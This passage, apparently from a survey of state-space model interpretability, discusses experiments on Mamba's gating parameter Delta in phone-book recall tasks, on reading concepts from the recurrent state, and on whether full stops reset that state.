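Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM number units stored the subject's grammatical number and protected it until the verb. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested whether Mamba-2 can be similarly selective. In their prompts to two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the name to look up came before the phone book. A model could therefore, in principle, ignore every other entry and store just one phone number.

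Both models did poorly with long phone books. When the researchers put the word "target" in front of the right entry, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these more than doubled. This label also let simple classifiers read the wanted information from the state more reliably and in earlier layers. The failure therefore arises when the model writes to its state, before it tries to answer.

Yarden and colleagues then copied the values of $\Delta$ from the labelled run into the unlabelled one, but only at the roughly ten tokens of the phone number. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the labelled run. Copying in the other direction lowered accuracy to the unlabelled level. Multiplying $\Delta$ at these tokens by a large factor made accuracy nearly perfect, and shrinking $\Delta$ brought accuracy close to zero.

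The delay arises because each token passes through the layers in order. With the label, classifiers could identify a token as part of the right entry from its representation after one or two layers. Without the label, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the difference several layers after that. By then, the token had already passed through the early and middle layers, where correcting the gates gave much of the benefit.

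This experiment is the clearest retest of an LSTM finding, and it confirms that what a model stores depends on gates that respond to the input. It tests how the model stores the phone number more directly than how it keeps it, because the researchers changed the gates at the number but not at the entries after it. The gates must also stay nearly shut through those entries to protect the number. A second experiment could test this by raising $\Delta$ at those entries and measuring how quickly the number disappears.

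### Concepts in the recurrent state

A single number in Mamba's state rarely has an obvious meaning. When Koren and colleagues analysed simplified Mamba models that had learned to recall pairs of items, the raw state looked like noise. The pairs became visible only after they projected the whole state back onto the vocabulary. We may therefore learn little about any one fact from a single unit's timescale.

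Wang and Reid used a similar idea on full language models. They calculated how a small change in a layer's state affects the model's final layer, averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, and used the result to translate states into words. They then looked for concepts that the model needs but doesn't write. For example, the model may first need to identify Seattle to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with".

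The state was compared with the residual stream, the representation of the current token that passes from layer to layer. The scores for Mamba-2 run from 0 to 1 and measure how highly the right concept ranked among the translated words.

| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Correcting a typo | 0.303 | 0.706 |
| Several-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 |
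| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 |

The state was better on all six of Wang and Reid's tasks for Mamba-2, and on four or five for the other Mamba models. In lists of 80 words, earlier words could remain readable in the state while their visibility in the residual stream changed. Wang and Reid did not estimate timescales, so it is unknown whether slow heads hold these concepts.

When the researchers replaced one concept with another in the state, they could often make the model name the new one. But when a question required a further step, the model often gave the new concept itself instead of the answer that followed from it.

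Hybrid models such as Nemotron also store entries for earlier tokens in their attention layers, and Wang and Reid's method did not read these entries. A concept missing from the recurrent state could still be available to the model through these entries, so forgetting in the state matters less in a hybrid than in a purely recurrent model.

### Full stops

Chien and colleagues' LSTM discarded most of its information about a sentence at the full stop. The list experiment partly shows whether Mamba does the same, because each fact in the list ends with a full stop. The slow channels that Airlangga and colleagues identified kept most of their contents over the whole list, so they can't have reset at each full stop. But these channels were a small, specially selected group, and a few units in the LSTM also kept information across sentence boundaries, so Mamba's other channels might still reset.

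Researchers could easily check this with the Mamba equation by recording $\Delta$ at full stops and at commas in ordinary text and comparing the resulting forget gates in each channel. Full stops in abbreviations would be a useful control, since Hermans and Schrauwen's network ignored them. If $\Delta$ rises only when a sentence ends, the layer is erasing old values from its state at the boundary. If $\Delta$ doesn't rise but a context swap still shows a loss in a channel's output, the loss must come from the channel's input or from how the layer reads its state.
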